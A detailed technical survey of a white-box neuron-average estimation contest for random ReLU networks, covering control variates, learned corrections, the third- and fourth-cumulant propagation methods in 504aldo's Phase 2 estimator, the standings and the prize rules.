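Suppose a neuron in a middle layer has a true average of 0.500 and a sampled average of 0.510, and that an error there reaches a final neuron at 0.8 times its size. The sampled average of the final neuron is then about 0.008 too high, and the entry can subtract that amount if it has calculated the middle average correctly. If the calculation gives 0.496 instead, the entry subtracts 0.8 × 0.014 = 0.0112 and ends up 0.0032 too low. More runs would shrink the sampling error of 0.010 but not the calculation's error of 0.004, so any error in the calculated average biases the final estimate.

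Liston, in *Bias–Variance Tradeoff Across Control Layers*, works out how much of the correction to apply. Let A be the variance of the sampled final average without a control. Let U be the variance of the middle layer's sampling error after the correction has carried it to the final layer, S its covariance with the final sampling error, and D the squared error that the calculated average contributes. If the entry subtracts a fraction γ of the correction, its expected squared error is

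A − 2γS + γ²(U + D)

and the best fraction is γ = S/(U + D). With a perfect calculation D is zero, and the formula reduces to the factor 1 − ρ².

For example, let A = 1 and S = U = 0.6. A perfect calculation would lower the error to 0.4. If D is also 0.6, the best fraction is one half and the error falls only to 0.7. With ten times as many runs, A, S and U all shrink to a tenth while D stays at 0.6. The control then removes about 5 per cent of the error instead of 30. So the more an entry samples, the more accurate its calculation has to be to remain useful.

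In Liston's measurements on 20 networks, an uncorrected calculation was worth using with 30,000 runs, where a strength of 0.1 was the best of the three tested. With 60,000 runs, the best strength was zero, meaning the calculation was no longer worth using.

### Which layer to use

The first layer's averages are known exactly, but they are little help in predicting what happens 31 layers later. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that amalgonim measured a gain of 0.93, a small loss, from using this layer as a control. hyojun_kwon's forum summary, *Monetizing the approach to the moment-propagation frontier*, gives about 1.2. A control with the best possible coefficients can't make results worse, so amalgonim's loss probably comes from estimating the coefficients from a limited number of runs.

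At the other end, hyojun_kwon found that the next-to-last layer would give a gain of about 110 if its true averages were available, but using calculated averages gave a worse result than plain sampling. The useful layers were in between, around 5 to 8. *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* reports a gain of 2.39 when the coefficients were fitted on half of the runs and tested on the other half. The graded entry uses layer 6 and had an adjusted score of 2.90 × 10⁻⁷, less than half that of plain sampling.

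Liston separated the two effects of depth by running the same control on 30 networks, once with calculated averages and once with nearly exact ones:

| Layer of the control | Error removed, calculated averages | Error removed, nearly exact averages |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 7% | 19% |
| 18 | 4% | 30% |
| 24 | 2% | 45% |

A later layer predicts the final sampling error better because fewer layers separate it from the output. But the calculation's errors have also had more layers to build up. With the methods contestants had, this added error outweighed the better prediction.

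hyojun_kwon tried to work out how much better the calculation would have to be. Moving the calculated averages at layer 12 a fifth of the way towards the truth would already have beaten the best control at layer 8. This makes the target sound close, but it assumes that all the errors shrink in proportion. When hyojun_kwon tried a learned calculation whose errors were 23 per cent smaller overall, the part of them that reached the final estimate was 11 per cent larger. The final layer is sensitive to some combinations of errors and hardly notices others, so a better average score at the middle layer doesn't guarantee a better answer.

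### Team Puffi's scoring entry

Team Puffi added a control to one of the best samplers in the contest, the complete set of 129 bases. The entry calculates the averages of the first nine layers from the weights. It carries forward the means, the full covariance matrix and selected third and fourth cumulants, and adds a correction with 90 coefficients that the team fitted in advance. At layer 9, the squared error of this calculation was about half that of ARC's K = 3 calculation.

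The entry then estimates how an error at layer 9 affects the last layer by fitting a linear relation between the values at the two layers, using 18,432 of its own runs. The fit uses ridge regression, a least-squares method that discourages large coefficients. The entry takes the difference between the sampled and calculated averages at layer 9, applies the fitted relation to it, and subtracts three quarters of the result.

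The correction reduced the raw error on 50 networks from 3.11 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.56 × 10⁻⁷, or by 17.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 7.8 to 26.3 per cent. It lowered the error on 34 of the networks and raised it on the other 16. Team Puffi had generated these networks itself and had used them before, so this was not an independent test, although it seems fairly certain that the correction reduces the error overall.

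A reduction of 17.6 per cent is a gain of 1.21, about half of hyojun_kwon's 2.39. One likely reason is that Team Puffi started from much better inputs. hyojun_kwon observed that evenly spread inputs and a middle-layer control remove much of the same error. Spreading the inputs more evenly gave a gain of about 1.4 without the control and no measurable gain with it.

### Weighted blends

A simpler way to combine two estimates is to take a weighted average. If their errors are uncorrelated and their expected squared errors are E₁ and E₂, the best weight for the first is E₂/(E₁ + E₂), and the blend has an expected squared error of E₁E₂/(E₁ + E₂), which is lower than either E₁ or E₂. Combining two equally good estimates halves the expected squared error, while adding an estimate whose expected squared error is 100 times larger reduces it by only about one per cent.

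Blending two estimates of similar quality can reduce error. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a Phase 2 entry that takes 75 per cent of its answer from covariance propagation and 25 per cent from about 4,000 sampled runs. On 100 public networks it scored 3.04 × 10⁻⁷, which is 24.85 per cent below the baseline of 4.05 × 10⁻⁷. The sampled estimate alone had 2.65 times the error of covariance propagation, but including it still helped because the correlation between the two sets of errors was only 0.038. The contestant had fixed the weights before seeing these results. Tuning them would have gained almost nothing, since the best weight for covariance propagation was about 73 per cent.

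The baseline was the covariance propagation example in the organisers' starter kit, not a leading entry. In the same round, 504aldo used third cumulants and scored 5.40 × 10⁻⁹, more than 50 times lower. The blend also used about four times as much computation as its baseline, but this did not affect the score because both stayed below 10 per cent of the budget. If the formula had counted all the computation, the blend would have scored about three times worse than its baseline. The experiment is only weak evidence that blending uses computation efficiently, although it is good evidence that the errors were nearly unrelated.

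In Phase 1 the two kinds of estimate differed too much in accuracy for a simple blend to help much. Even after pscamillo's correction for scale, covariance propagation had more than 100 times the error of the best samplers, so its best weight in a blend is less than one per cent. andrei_bulzan's entry also gained little from blending. It moves the sampled averages in the last layer, before the final ReLU, 1.9 per cent of the way towards calculated ones. This and a single scale factor together lowered the error by 1.4 per cent. trim_qewas found that the best weight for the calculation was zero with 64 times the computation.

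*A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) describes an entry that samples 31 layers, calculates the last one with a bell-curve formula and corrections for skewness and heavy tails, and then applies a correction learned in advance. It scored 4.98 × 10⁻⁷, better than plain sampling but behind entries that only sampled, using well-chosen inputs. jamesrahenry calculated the last layer in another sampler and found that the error was 1.35 times that of the ordinary sampled average.

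### Learned corrections in the warm-up

A calculation method produces similar errors on similar networks, unlike sampling, where the errors are random. A contestant can therefore measure the method's errors on thousands of random networks in advance and train a program to predict them.

The leading entries in the warm-up round appear to have combined variants of ARC's factorised K = 3 propagation with learned networks that took the cumulant estimates as inputs. Details are scarce because the round did not require written descriptions. The approach suited eight-layer networks, where K = 3 was still fairly accurate and fitted within the budget. hyojun_kwon puts the leading warm-up scores at about 5 × 10⁻⁸, roughly a fiftieth of the score of plain sampling.

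hyojun_kwon's own warm-up entry is a simpler and better documented example. For each neuron, its calculation already produces the mean and standard deviation of the weighted sum, the skewness, and the fraction of inputs for which the neuron is on. A linear formula for each layer turns these numbers into a correction to the neuron's average, and the next layer's calculation starts from the corrected value. On networks that had played no part in the fitting, this reduced the final error from 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The entry then blended the result with a sampled estimate, giving each neuron its own weight, and scored 8.7 × 10⁻⁷.

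### Predicting the error at layer 22

Liston's table of control layers shows that a better calculation at a late layer would help a great deal, so Liston trained a small recurrent network, with 51,842 parameters, to predict the calculation's error. The network goes through the layers in order and keeps a memory for each neuron. At every layer it receives 16 numbers per neuron: nine from the calculation, five from the sampled runs, and two that carry its earlier predictions forward through the weight matrix. Liston obtained the training targets by running thousands of random networks on 320,000 inputs each.

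The entry uses the corrected averages at layer 22 and subtracts 60 per cent of the resulting correction from the final sampled average. Compared with the best result from the calculation alone, the learned correction lowered the raw error on 20 networks by 17 per cent with 30,000 runs and 19 per cent with 60,000.

Liston deliberately did not give the recurrent network the difference between the sampled and calculated averages. A network given this difference could learn to shift the calculated average to match the sampled one. The control would then have nothing to subtract, even though the sampling error remained.

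Some of this happened anyway, because the five sampled inputs come from the same runs as the estimate. Liston repeated the estimate on 48 networks with eight independent batches of runs each. Batch-to-batch changes in the learned correction had a correlation of 0.885 with the sampling error at layer 22. The control explained 67 per cent of the variance of the final sampling error before the learned correction and 42 per cent after it. Averaging the learned correction over batches lowered the squared error by another 23 per cent, but the entry had only one batch.

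The entry had a raw error of 1.22 × 10⁻⁶ and scored 1.33 × 10⁻⁷, using about 11 per cent of the budget. When the layer-22 control first replaced an earlier one, the raw error fell by 22.5 per cent but the score improved by only 1.3 per cent, because the extra calculation offset most of the gain. Liston had met the same problem with an earlier control at layer 8, where a more accurate calculation lowered the raw error by 29.5 per cent but made the score 17 per cent worse.

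### A fully learned calculation

In *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, Pepper (2026), who competed as keenanpepper, trained the whole propagation on 499,000 random networks with measured averages. The program does no sampling when it makes its estimate. It carries forward the means, the covariances, the third cumulants in which one neuron appears twice, and 32 other numbers per neuron whose meaning is learned in training. Restricting the third cumulants leaves n² of them instead of n³. By Pepper's count, carrying all of them would have taken between 1.4 and 3.4 times the budget.

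The program had a raw error of 1.50 × 10⁻⁵ and scored 1.95 × 10⁻⁶. The training helped, since switching off all the learned parts made the error 4.8 times larger. But evenly spread sampling with the same number of operations would have had about a quarter of the program's error.

Pepper had designed the program around an attention network, which lets the correction for one pair of neurons depend on all the other neurons in the layer. In the forum post *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, Pepper says that development took roughly ninety experiments. The attention network accounted for 61 per cent of the computation counted against the budget. After the round, Pepper set its output to zero and tested the program on 100 networks. The error rose from 1.6325 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.6329 × 10⁻⁵, so the attention network was contributing almost nothing to the program's accuracy.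 Deleting it would have brought the entry below a tenth of the budget and improved its score to 1.50 × 10⁻⁶.

The attention network may have failed partly because it corrected only one pair of neurons in eight at each layer. Correcting every pair would have taken 26 per cent of the budget. Pepper suspects that one in eight was too few to be useful with such rough third cumulants, but did not retrain the program with attention as its only correction, which would have tested the idea.

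Most of the improvement came from much smaller parts, especially two learned corrections, one to the covariances and one to the third cumulants, which together took 4 per cent of the computation. Removing the covariance correction made the error 3.5 times larger. Removing both made it only 2.3 times larger, because the third-cumulant correction increased the error when used without the covariance correction. The parts had adapted to each other's errors, much as errors cancel in the calculations without learning.

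### When corrections carried over to new networks

Pepper's program was about as accurate on new networks as on the 40 used to choose its final version. Its error was 1.70 × 10⁻⁵ on those 40, and 1.70 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.63 × 10⁻⁵ on two sets of 100 new networks. Henry's layer-by-layer coefficients and hyojun_kwon's linear correction also worked on new networks. All three programs applied the same correction rule to every network, and the correction changed the averages that the next layer received.

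How contestants trained a correction also mattered. hyojun_kwon used 30 networks to train a replacement for the calculation of a single layer, and on new networks it was 40 per cent more accurate than the original. Applied 32 times in a row, it produced a final error of about 0.011, more than 100 times that of the original calculation. It had been trained to improve a single step from given inputs, but not to correct for its own earlier errors. Pepper trained through all 32 layers at once, and Henry fitted each layer using the output of the corrected layers before it.

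Corrections added only at the end did badly. pscamillo trained a model to predict the remaining error in the final layer, but it made the estimates slightly worse on new networks. The predictable part of the error shrank by a factor of about 2.7 every five layers and had practically vanished by the final layer.

Attempts to adjust an estimator to each network failed too. hyojun_kwon tried choosing the control layer with a rule based on how far apart the sampled and calculated averages were. The rule lowered the error by 4 per cent on the ten networks used to tune it, but raised it by about 10 per cent on 20 new networks and made almost no difference on another 30.

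trim_qewas offers an explanation for failures of this kind. The best adjustment for a particular network depends on the direction of its sampling error. If every error changed sign, the adjustment would have to change sign too. The statistics that an estimator can compute about its own errors depend on their squares, so they would stay the same. They can indicate how large the error is likely to be, but not which way to correct it.

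## How propagation overtook sampling in wider networks

Propagation beat sampling in Phase 2, reversing the result of Phase 1. 504aldo estimates that plain sampling scores about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ on the Phase 2 networks, which had 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. The organisers' covariance propagation example scored 3.93 × 10⁻⁷, and the best entries that also used third cumulants scored around 5 × 10⁻⁹ or less.

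AIcrowd had chosen the new shape to help cumulant propagation, though it expected that 16 layers would still be a challenge. The theory of Wu and colleagues implied that propagation with K = 4, which lost to sampling in networks with eight layers and width 256, would beat sampling again in wider networks.

Their conjecture that the error divided by V grows as (L/n)^K also gives the size of the improvement. L/n fell from 1/8 to 1/64, so for K = 3 the normalised error should be 8³ = 512 times smaller. The Phase 1 raw error was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing by 512 and allowing for the larger variance in Phase 2 gives 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, and 504aldo's first graded entry with third cumulants had a raw error of 4.46 × 10⁻⁸. This close agreement is partly luck, since the same calculation for K = 2 gives 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, about half the measured error.

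The change of shape also hurt sampling. Most of the best published Phase 1 entries used a complete set of mutually unbiased bases, which has n(n + 2) directions for a network of width n. At width 1,024 that is 1,050,624, or 16 times as many runs as the Phase 2 budget allows. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* considered an incomplete set with six bases, but dropped it because even 32 bases had done badly in Phase 1. Its sampler used opposite pairs and whitening instead, and had about half the error expected from plain sampling with the same 4,038 runs.

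The best published sampler in Phase 1 scored 7.6 times better than plain sampling. With the same advantage in Phase 2, it would have scored about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 30 times worse than 504aldo's final score of 5.40 × 10⁻⁹.

### Third cumulants as a list of sources

504aldo published their estimator in September, about five weeks before submissions closed, along with a record of 25 failed ideas. A language model wrote the code under their direction. Their entry is the best documented of the strong Phase 2 entries.

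The budget allows 1,024 products of two n-by-n matrices. The largest term in Wu and colleagues' count for factorised K = 3 propagation, 30n³L², is equivalent to 3,840 such products, or 3.75 times as many. 504aldo therefore first had to make the calculation fit the budget.

The estimator stores the third cumulants as a sum of what 504aldo calls sources, one for each layer. Every ReLU layer creates new third cumulants, and these form that layer's source. The weights and ReLUs of all the later layers then transform it. For three different neurons a, b and c, the main new term is a chain of two covariances, such as Cov(a,b) × Cov(b,c). Leaving out the coefficients, the estimator stores this chain as

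Σ_j A_aj P_bj A_cj

When the source is created, A is the table of covariances and P is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), so only the term with j = b is nonzero, and it equals the chain. At each later layer, the estimator multiplies both tables by the fraction of inputs for which each neuron is on, and then by the weight matrix. P therefore gives the effect of a small change in each neuron of the original layer on each neuron of the current one.

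### Only two slices of the cube

The ReLU step needs to know only two slices of the cube of third cumulants. One contains κ(z_i, z_i, z_i) for each neuron, which measures how lopsided its distribution is. The other is an n-by-n table D of the cumulants in which one neuron appears twice:

D_ic = κ(z_i, z_i, z_c)

The first slice corrects the averages and the second corrects the covariances. Cumulants of three different neurons also pass through the ReLU, but the estimator accounts for these only by rescaling the rows of A and P, without computing the cumulants. In an oracle test, 504aldo supplied exact values for the two slices and got the same result as the full calculation. An efficient estimator therefore needs a fast way to compute D.

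D also has to be accurate. 504aldo estimates that a relative error of ε in D raises the final squared error by about 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ × ε². A 2 per cent error adds 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, or about 8 per cent of the final entry's raw error. A 10 per cent error adds 4.2 × 10⁻⁸, which would triple that raw error. The rule rests on only two measurements, but it gave 504aldo a quick way to reject approximations.

### From seven matrix products to four

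Each source also has a third table, M, for new cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. With coefficients w_j that depend on the layer where the source began, its contribution to D is

D_ic = Σ_j [2w_j A_ij P_ij A_cj + w_j A_ij² P_cj + (1/3) P_ij² M_cj + (2/3) M_ij P_ij P_cj]

Multiplying three tables by the weights takes three matrix products. Each of the four terms in the sum takes one more, because it is the product of a table indexed by i and j and another indexed by c and j. That makes seven matrix products per source at every layer.

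504aldo noticed that, apart from a small remainder, each column of M is a multiple of the corresponding column of P plus a multiple of the corresponding column of A. The estimator can therefore rebuild M from P and A, which saves one product. Substituting this sum for M_cj also leaves only terms that end in A_cj or P_cj. The estimator adds up everything that multiplies A_cj and computes one product, then does the same for P_cj. Carrying A and P forward takes two more products, for a total of four.

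A source created at the first layer passes through 15 more layers, one created at the second passes through 14, and so on, which makes 120 updates. At seven products each they take 840 products, or 82 per cent of the budget, and at four they take 480, or 47 per cent. The measured totals, which include the covariances and smaller steps, fell from 83 to 50 per cent. (504aldo had started from ARC's reference code with a simpler selection of terms, which is why even the version with seven products fitted.)

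The results before and after this change matched to within 32-bit rounding error. The remainder of M takes only 16 extra columns, and using 64 raised the final error by about 2.5 per cent.

### A fourth cumulant from the covariances

The largest later gain in accuracy came from fourth cumulants. The augmented K = 3 algorithm of Wu and colleagues keeps the part of them that can be recovered from sums over a repeated neuron. In essence, this is an n-by-n table

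G_jk = Σ_i κ(h_i, h_i, h_j, h_k)

which describes how the relation between neurons j and k changes when the values in the layer are large overall. Carrying this information exactly would have taken another seven products per source at every layer, and at least 95 per cent of the budget.

504aldo compared G with quantities that the estimator already had, and found that for two different neurons

G_jk ≈ λ C_jk

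where C is the covariance matrix and λ is a single number for each layer. The estimator can therefore recreate half a million different entries of G from one stored number, without keeping any fourth cumulants from earlier layers. 504aldo fitted the 16 values of λ on eight public networks. The entries on the diagonal of G don't follow the rule, and using it for them as well made the error 15 times larger.

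In tests on local networks, the raw error was 4.20 × 10⁻⁸ without this part of the fourth cumulants, 2.23 × 10⁻⁸ with the approximation and 2.04 × 10⁻⁸ with the exact calculation. The approximation gives about 90 per cent of the exact calculation's improvement for almost no computation. When 504aldo added eight other matrices to the formula, the error fell by only another one per cent.

The fourth cumulants reduce the error through their effect on the third cumulants. When 504aldo used G to correct the other quantities but left it out of the third cumulants, the error rose to 9.2 × 10⁻⁸, twice as large as with no fourth cumulants. As in Phase 1, making one part of the calculation more accurate increased the overall error.

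### Why the rule might hold

504aldo leaves open why G should be proportional to the covariance. The formula behind Team Puffi's mechanistic Phase 1 entry suggests a reason. Suppose that some inputs make all the values in a layer larger and others make them smaller, so that the whole covariance matrix is multiplied by a random factor with variance s². The formula then gives

κ(h_i, h_i, h_j, h_k) = s² (C_ii C_jk + 2 C_ij C_ik)

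Summing the first term over i gives C_jk times the layer's total variance. The second term is a product of small covariances with varying signs, so its sum should be much smaller in a wide layer. G is then nearly proportional to C, and λ is s² times the total variance.

Under the same formula, a neuron's own fourth cumulant is 3s² times its squared variance, so λ should be roughly proportional to the average fourth cumulant divided by the average variance. 504aldo compared networks and found this proportionality at every layer. Using it to adjust λ to each network improved the score by only 1.3 per cent.

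Another contestant tested a similar rule for a different slice of the fourth cumulants, κ(h_i, h_i, h_j, h_j), and it failed. The covariances could explain 99.8 per cent of this slice at the first layer but only 4.5 per cent at the fifteenth. 504aldo replied that this slice contributes little to the part of G that the rule covers, and reported a new fit on eight networks that explained at least 95 per cent of G from layer 3 onwards. The formula is consistent with both results. It gives κ(h_i, h_i, h_j, h_j) = s² (C_ii C_jj + 2C_ij²), which is positive whether the covariance of i and j is positive or negative.

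A random overall size can't fully explain the departure from a bell curve, however. When 504aldo also modeled the departure as a mixture of normal distributions of different sizes, the error was 2.33 × 10⁻⁶, more than 100 times that of the final entry.

### New sources and the last layer

Two smaller changes followed. One accounted for how the third cumulants that a ReLU creates depend partly on those it receives, an effect 504aldo had so far left out. This lowered the raw error by 8 per cent and took little computation, because 16 columns were enough to describe the effect and 32 were no better.

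The estimator needs only the averages from the last layer, so it can skip the table D and the covariances between different neurons there without changing the answer. It still needs each neuron's own third cumulant. Setting those to zero in the last layer alone made the error ten times larger.

### Shared subspaces for old sources

By the last layers, most of the computation goes to sources created many layers earlier. These older sources are easier to compress because each weight matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, so over several layers a few directions come to dominate the table P. One layer after a source is created, the 128 most important directions account for 53 per cent of the sum of P's squared entries. After five layers, they account for at least 92 per cent.

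504aldo's estimator approximates the tables of any source more than four layers old with combinations of 384 columns, which all the old sources share. For sources more than seven layers old, it uses a smaller set of 224 columns inside the first. The matrix products for an old source then have one side of length 384 or 224 instead of 1,024. Together, the two changes reduced the share of the budget used from 47.8 to 36.7 per cent and raised the raw error by about 3 per cent.

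There is little room to cut the number of columns further. Cutting the first group from 384 columns to 256 raised the error by 22 per cent, and cutting the oldest sources from 224 to 128 raised it by 15 per cent. Using 192 columns for the oldest sources looked best on two networks but not on eight, so 504aldo kept 224.

This kind of compression doesn't work for young sources, because P starts as the identity matrix, in which every direction matters equally. When 504aldo restricted all the tables to 512 shared columns from the start, the error was 14 times larger.

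### Faster matrix multiplication

Nearly all the computation now went into multiplying large matrices, so 504aldo turned to the Strassen–Winograd method, which skye_nygaard had used for sampling in Phase 1. Each level of recursion removes an eighth of the remaining multiplications, so five levels leave 51 per cent of them. Using the method throughout cut the estimator's share of the budget from 36.7 to 25.3 per cent without changing its accuracy. ARC, the contest's sponsor, confirmed on 11 September that contestants could use the method through flopscope, with any number of levels.

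A contestant who had adopted 504aldo's code later reported that going from five levels to seven, which splits the matrices into 8-by-8 blocks, lowered the share of the budget used from 25.4 to 24.5 per cent and the score from 5.42 × 10⁻⁹ to 5.23 × 10⁻⁹. In local tests, eight levels used slightly more computation than seven.

The limit follows from a rough count of operations. An ordinary product of two m-by-m matrices takes about 2m³ operations. The seven half-size products that replace it take 1.75m³, and Winograd's version of the method adds 15 additions of blocks with m²/4 entries each, or 3.75m² operations. The 0.25m³ saved exceeds the 3.75m² added only if m is above 15. Splitting 16-by-16 blocks therefore barely reduces the total, and splitting 8-by-8 blocks increases it.

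### Error and cost after each step

The table lists 504aldo's graded entries in order.

| Change | Raw error | Share of budget | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' covariance propagation | 3.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.024 | 3.93 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Third cumulants, with four products per source | 4.46 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.499 | 2.22 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Fourth cumulants from the covariances | 2.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.492 | 1.11 × 10⁻⁸ |
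| Effect of third cumulants on new sources | 2.08 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.509 | 1.06 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Shorter calculation for the last layer | 2.08 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.478 | 9.95 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Shared columns for old sources | 2.12 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.383 | 8.10 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Fewer columns for the oldest sources | 2.15 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.367 | 7.90 × 10⁻⁹ |
| λ adjusted to each network | 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.367 | 7.80 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Strassen–Winograd, one level | 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.346 | 7.37 × 10⁻⁹ |
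| Strassen–Winograd, five levels | 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.268 | 5.70 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Strassen–Winograd for the remaining large products | 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.253 | 5.40 × 10⁻⁹ |

Adding third cumulants made the estimate 88 times more accurate, but the score improved only 18-fold because the computation now exceeded a tenth of the budget. The next two steps hardly changed the accuracy but halved the computation, which improved the score by another factor of two.

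The final score is about 220 times better than plain sampling's. Both methods are above the lower limit on the compute factor, so this is also the ratio of their errors at equal computation. Wu and colleagues had found a factor of 10 to 100 in networks of width 256 with only four layers.

### Attempts that failed

504aldo tested most of the rejected ideas on eight public networks. Several aimed to avoid keeping the old sources, which still used 107 of the final entry's 260 or so matrix products. Keeping only the youngest four or five sources made the error 6 to 14 times larger, because even a source from the first few layers affects the last layer. An earlier test with four sources gave an error of 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, nearly 50 times that of the final entry.

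The ReLU step uses only two slices of the cube, but the next weight matrix mixes all the neurons, so the slices at the next layer depend on the whole cube at this one, including the cumulants of three different neurons. 504aldo tried keeping only the two slices for the old sources and got an error of 9.1 × 10⁻⁷. Leaving out the three-neuron cumulants loses about a fifth of D at every layer, measured by its squared entries, and 504aldo could not predict the lost part from anything else the estimator had calculated.

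A rebuilt version of one of Team Puffi's Phase 1 methods reached about the same error, 9.8 × 10⁻⁷, for the same reason. An error this size would have been small in Phase 1 compared with that of any other calculation from the weights, but it was far too large in the wider networks.

Improving covariance propagation without adding third cumulants across different neurons didn't help either. Corrections for each neuron's own skewness and heavy tails left the error between 4 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, no better than the organisers' example. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* added the covariance series' second term, which the example omits, and the error rose by 1.2 per cent on the one network tested. One network is too few to tell whether the term is harmful, but the small change fits Wu and colleagues' expectation that the term would hardly matter at large width.

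Sampling could no longer improve 504aldo's estimate much. Plain sampling with the whole budget has a raw error of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, so its best weight in a blend with the estimate would be less than 2 per cent. To be useful as a correction, sampling would have needed 33 to 300 times less variance, but the best control variate 504aldo found reduced the variance by a factor of only 1.5. Learned corrections to the final averages also helped little. No quantity available in the last layer had a correlation above 0.09 with the remaining error, and a fitted correction improved the result by about one per cent.

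504aldo also went through about 25 research papers without finding a usable method. Much of the theory of wide networks averages over the random weights. Those weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the third cumulants average to zero. The work they found on networks with fixed weights stopped at covariances.

### Why this representation cannot get much cheaper

504aldo argues that no further compression of the sources would reduce the computation to the leaders' level, because the formula for D multiplies the tables entry by entry, as in A_ij P_ij, before summing the products.

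Suppose every column of A and P is a combination of two shared columns, q₁ and q₂. Multiplying a column of A by a column of P, entry by entry, gives a combination of q₁q₁, q₁q₂ and q₂q₂. These products are generally not combinations of q₁ and q₂. With r shared columns there are r(r + 1)/2 products. For r = 224 that is 25,200, far more than the 1,024 columns of the full table. The estimator can't do this step in compressed form, so it has to rebuild the full tables first. Rebuilding a table from its r shared columns takes as much computation as carrying those columns to the next layer.

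Sharing columns therefore cuts the computation for an old source by about half, but can't cut it tenfold. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of full tables, and at layer 14 the estimator still has to form 28 of them, eight for the four young sources and 20 for the ten old ones.

One workaround 504aldo checked was to combine all the old sources into a single small cube with r entries along each side. Handling it would take about r³/n² matrix products per layer, which is 10.7 for r = 224 and 54 for r = 384, while the existing method takes between 6 and 14. The small cube would save computation only with fewer than about 150 shared columns, and with so few columns the error rises sharply.

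Another approach is to merge the sources into fewer columns before calculating D. The relative error in D was 39 per cent with a total of 4,096 columns and 3 to 14 per cent with 8,192, while the estimator needs an error of about 2 per cent. No small group of columns dominates, as the most important quarter accounts for only 73 per cent of the total.

These arguments apply to estimators that store third cumulants as separate sources with tables of this kind. They don't rule out a different representation, and the leading entries suggest a better one exists.

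### What is known about the leading entries

On 10 September, the top entries on the public leaderboard had raw errors between 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ and 2.0 × 10⁻⁸. The first-placed entry, by marius_binner, had an error of 1.71 × 10⁻⁸ and used 15.8 per cent of the budget, for a score of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. Team Puffi used 14.9 per cent of the budget, suliman_tadros 15.2 and J2W 16.4. All four were about as accurate as 504aldo's entry or slightly more so, and used roughly 60 per cent as much computation.

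There appear to be no public descriptions of these four methods, although write-ups were due on 24 October. Their errors and compute use are therefore the only evidence from which to infer what they did differently.

504aldo pointed out that without the old sources, their own estimator would use 15.0 per cent of the budget, almost the same as the leaders. But it would also be at least six times less accurate. 504aldo concluded that the leaders had found a way to include the same information with almost no extra computation. The similar budget use is weak evidence for this, because a different method could use a similar amount of computation by coincidence.

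marius_binner's accuracy is more informative. 504aldo estimated that their own approach, with all its compression removed, would have an error of about 1.94 × 10⁻⁸ on the leaderboard's networks. Calculating G exactly would lower this only slightly, judging by the local tests. An error of 1.71 × 10⁻⁸ therefore suggests that marius_binner's method included more of the fourth cumulants, or some other information that 504aldo's left out. 504aldo's best guess was that the leading methods did not keep a separate source for each layer at all.

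## Standings, removed entries and prizes

Prizes depend only on how selected entries do when AIcrowd reruns them on new networks after the round, not on public leaderboard places such as marius_binner's lead in September. During a round, AIcrowd runs every entry on 100 networks but publishes the score from only 50. The other 50 let it check whether an entry does much better on the public networks than on hidden ones.

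In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner asked whether the public networks would count towards the Phase 1 prizes. AIcrowd explained that each team could select up to two entries. If a team selected none, AIcrowd would take its two best from the public leaderboard. The new networks have the same width and depth as those of the round, but come from secret random seeds that AIcrowd has not used before.

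AIcrowd said it would choose the number of new networks after seeing the entries, to separate close scores reliably. On 50 networks, the average error of a good Phase 1 entry is uncertain by about 10 per cent, while the best published entries are only 6 or 7 per cent apart. Reducing the uncertainty to 2 per cent would take about 1,250 networks, or fewer if the same networks are hard for every entry. If two entries are still too close, AIcrowd first adds more networks, then compares their errors over all layers and their use of computation.

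Contestants also have reason to be cautious about the rerun, because a single failed network ruins an entry's average. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, pranay212 used 56,000 pairs of opposite directions instead of the full 65,536, because the full set was more accurate but left no margin on networks that needed more computation than usual. nitiz_khanal chose a number of runs that would fit the budget even if the entry could not leave out any neurons. Team Puffi used its second slot in the rerun for a version of its main entry that took 10 per cent less computation but had a slightly worse public score.

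### The prize money

AIcrowd offers $150,000 in fixed prizes, and four fifths of the money in each phase goes to the best scores.

| Prize | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, first place | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Best score, second place | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Best score, third place | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Best algorithmic contribution | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $50,000 | $100,000 |

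There are also community awards, typically $500 to $5,000 each, for contributions such as useful feedback, bug reports and public write-ups. The contestant keenanpepper made a similar contribution by publishing the measured averages of 500,000 random networks, and several other contestants used them.

Winners must release their code under an open-source licence. If a team refuses, its prize goes to the next eligible team, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026). People who live in areas under comprehensive American, European, British or United Nations sanctions may compete and keep their rank, but AIcrowd can't pay them a prize.

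### How ARC judges the contribution prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awards the prize for algorithmic contribution at its own discretion. In its guidelines, ARC says it is looking for the method that most improves the understanding of white-box estimation for random MLPs. It prefers mechanistic methods and is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants, careful performance optimisation, and opaque code optimised by a language model, though it does not rule these out. For example, a sampling method can still interest ARC if it relies on a clever observation about the network's structure, and so can a language model's code if people can decipher it.

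ARC expected to start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries, roughly the top ten and possibly more. It would then choose the entry whose new mechanistic ideas had most improved performance over known methods. Each write-up must describe exactly one graded entry, in enough detail for an independent practitioner to reproduce the important results. Contestants must also label any guesswork as such. ARC warned that it might skip an entry entirely if it noticed dubious claims stated as fact.

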